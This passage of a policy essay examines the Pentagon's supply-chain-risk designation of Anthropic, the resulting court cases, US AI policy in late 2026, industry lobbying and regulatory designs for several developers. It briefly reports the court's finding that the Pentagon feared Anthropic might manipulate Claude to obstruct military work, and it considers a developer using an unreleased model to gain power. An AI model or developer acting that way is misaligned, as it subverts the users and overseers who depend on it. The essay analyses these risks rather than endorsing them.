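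Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defends the government on military grounds. He argues that commanders can't plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. His argument about planning is a reasonable case for choosing another supplier, but it doesn't justify a boycott.

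Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It won almost completely in California, where the court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and the evidence showed that Anthropic couldn't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo had emailed Amodei to say "we are very close here" about a possible contract.

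The case in Washington, which concerns a supply chain law that the legal blog Notice & Comment calls rarely used, has gone the other way so far. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military supplies in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the three judges suggested at the hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company might be reason enough for the designation.

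Those two judges ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority thought the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing military work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of defence work, but the California judgment went against the wider boycott.

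On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

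### What one refusal achieved

Anthropic showed that a large developer can refuse the US government and survive. Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, roughly 0.3 per cent of its annualised revenue, which had reached $30 billion by the end of March. The boycott was a much bigger danger, and Anthropic gave the appeals court evidence that customers might cancel contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A start-up that sold mainly to defence contractors might not have survived until August.

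The refusal did far less to stop the Pentagon from getting the terms it wanted. According to DW, the companies that signed agreements for classified networks in May included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection, a start-up that makes open-weight models. Several of these mainly supply chips or cloud services, so the Pentagon had only a few real substitutes for Claude, but it needed only one. Winning in court wouldn't have changed this, because even the California judge who called the government's measures illegal and baseless said the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier.

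Developers could have blocked the Pentagon's terms only by refusing together. A company that refused alone would have lost the contract without preventing the use it objected to, so each had a reason to accept. Antitrust law, which keeps developers separate, also makes it harder for them to resist a government jointly, because an agreement between competitors to refuse a customer might be illegal.

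Employees were more willing than their employers to side with Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reported that about 70 people at OpenAI signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, as did Industry Trade Associations (2026), representing TechNet and three other groups. OpenAI and Google signed despite this opposition.

A company has more bargaining power with the government when its model is clearly better than its rivals' models. In April, less than two months after Trump's ban, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos, and the press reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying the model. When developers are close in ability, customers can easily switch and no company can dominate the rest, but a government can also easily replace any company that refuses its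 terms.

Under a national project, the president could have ended the same disagreement by appointing a new director. Nobody outside the project would have had a reason to sue, and the public might never have heard about it. Because Anthropic was independent, the Pentagon had to spend months changing suppliers, and a judge published 59 pages of findings. This independence did help spread power, but it gave the company much less than a veto.

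### US policy in December 2026

The US government had become much more involved in AI by the end of 2026, mostly without binding rules. The White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists an executive order of 2 June called *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. A directive on AI in national security followed three days later. Both came about two months after Anthropic announced that it would restrict its Mythos model.

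The Commerce Department now reviews leading models, but companies take part voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have put their top models through the process, according to *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight. David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that regulation would slow development or reduce competition.

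The government's voluntary reviews may not be fully voluntary, because the same government buys AI, grants export licences and recently banned Anthropic for refusing its terms. A company deciding whether to decline a review would have to consider that ban. However, there is no public evidence that any developer joined under threat, and each has its own reason to want a government check before releasing a dangerous model.

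In late September Trump met the heads of the largest AI companies, and his administration settled on a voluntary safety accord with the industry. The accord relies on outside audits and direct reports to company boards. Curi writes that officials believe these audits and reports carry consequences under securities law that rival traditional oversight. Presumably they mean that a company could be sued if it hid an auditor's warning from its investors. But securities law protects investors from false statements, so a company that openly disclosed a risk to public safety might not break any securities rule. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine developers that break the EU's AI Act.

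On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force to bring together the government's scattered work on AI. The announcement came the week after he met with the company heads, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

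Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force. He will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Accounts differ on who leads it with him. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, names the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as joint head, while Curi describes Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, as co-chair. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vice President Vance and Bessent are also members.

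The force has 120 days to make recommendations, a period that ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement on 4 October. Kupor thinks rigid legislation would quickly become obsolete, and has suggested that several agencies might divide AI regulation among themselves. For now the force only advises the president. But its members run agencies that can open antitrust cases, impose financial sanctions and gather intelligence, so a permanent version with its own powers could put great pressure on any developer.

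This supports part of Barnett and Scher's prediction. Governments stepped in once AI mattered to security, within about a year of the prediction. So far, though, the United States has influenced its developers through purchases, threats and voluntary reviews, and has left them as separate companies.

### How companies shape the rules

Companies also influence government. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield developers from state AI laws if they voluntarily cooperated with federal agencies. Trump's order of 11 December 2025 aimed to remove state laws that obstruct national AI policy, and by autumn 2026 the main federal check was a voluntary review. This outcome is close to what OpenAI wanted, but that doesn't prove OpenAI caused it, because many of Trump's advisers already opposed regulation.

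Congress has been harder to persuade. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although several large technology companies had supported the idea.

AI companies and their investors also spend heavily on elections, and they don't all support the same side. Leading the Future, a political fund that wants light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Because there were several developers, some industry money went towards stricter rules, though much less than went towards lighter ones.

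Personal connections matter too. Kupor was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government. Amodei believed such relationships worked against Anthropic. In a staff memo that leaked in March, he blamed the company's treatment partly on its failure to support Trump and its support for regulation. He is not a neutral witness, but the California court found that the government had punished Anthropic for its views.

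AI companies are among those proposing partnerships with the government, according to the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A developer that shared its profits with the government might expect lighter regulation in return.

Light rules help small and large developers in different ways. Suppose a compulsory review costs each developer $50 million. That is about 0.07 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but 25 per cent for a company with annual sales of $200 million. The post *taxi driver* describes the extreme case, a regime so strict that only the existing leaders can bring models to market. A light-touch regime spares the small company this cost. It also lets the leader get as far ahead as it can, which may be worth far more.

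Rules that apply only to the most capable models would spare small companies most of the burden, but they are also the rules that leading developers have most reason to shape. Konwinski warns that a company that controls access to the best AI can begin to see itself as the technology's governor. Such a company will often know more about its models than the officials who write the rules, so they will find its advice hard to ignore even when it is self-serving.

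### Several developers under one authority

A country could put its developers under a common authority without merging them. Barnett and Scher list ways for a government to reduce racing between companies, including shared safety standards, inspections, central allocation of compute and a limit on how many firms may operate. Companies could still compete freely under shared standards and inspections, but allocating compute and limiting the number of firms would let officials decide which developers grow and which close. That would give officials much of the control they would gain from a merger.

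A narrower option is to require approval only for models much more capable than any already approved. For example, a developer might need permission to train a model with more than three times the effective compute of the best approved one. If effective compute grows about twelvefold a year, the leading developer will reach that limit roughly every five months. If it doubles every month, the leading developer will reach the limit every seven weeks, and an agency that takes two months over each review will limit how fast every developer can advance.

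This would also narrow the gap between developers, because followers could keep working until they reached the same limit. A leader three months ahead that had to stop for two months would resume with a one-month lead. That would spread power more evenly among developers, but it would leave the leader less time to make its models safe.

Alex Chalmers makes a more general case for limits set by a higher authority in the Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*. He criticises activists who want local communities to build and govern small AI models instead of leaving AI to large companies. Somebody would still have to pay for the computers, set technical standards and settle disputes, and he thinks communities lack the money and legal authority to do these things by voluntary agreement.

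Chalmers prefers the model that the political economist Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting systems for sharing fisheries, forests and water. In eastern Spain, farmers' associations divide the water in each canal and watch their own members, while a tribunal in Valencia settles disputes between associations. He would leave most decisions about AI to bodies with relevant expertise. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify clinics that used unsafe tools, and insurers could charge those clinics more. States would handle the few problems that these bodies can't, such as protecting frontier models from theft and setting thresholds for dangerous abilities.

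One reader objected that the farmers Ostrom studied both used the water and wanted it to last, whereas a profession threatened by AI might call AI unsafe just to protect its members' jobs. That danger is real, but it is smaller where several bodies have a say and none can ban a product everywhere.

A bigger limitation is that these bodies can act only on AI that somebody sells. Chalmers admits they can't undo the concentration of frontier development in a few companies. They also couldn't stop a developer from using an unreleased model to gain power. The state would have to do that, so the authority at the top would need access to the companies' most secret work.

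An agency that can refuse approval with no appeal is a centre of power from the start, since it can block developers without anyone's permission. If it can only apply published tests, it has little room to use that power for its own ends. It becomes much more dangerous if it can approve one company's model and refuse a rival's equally safe one, or demand political favours in return for approval. It could then create a national project in practice by letting only one developer advance.

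Letting courts overrule the agency would help, as would barring the president from dismissing its members at will. Automatic approval after a deadline would stop officials from blocking a company by delay, but it would also let a dangerous model through whenever reviewers fell behind.

The supply chain law that Hegseth used against Anthropic also had safeguards, but the Pentagon conceded in court that it had not followed the required procedure. The California court gave its final judgment six months after Trump's ban. During those months, Anthropic could still sell new models to other customers. If the law had required government approval for each new model, officials could have stopped those sales as well.
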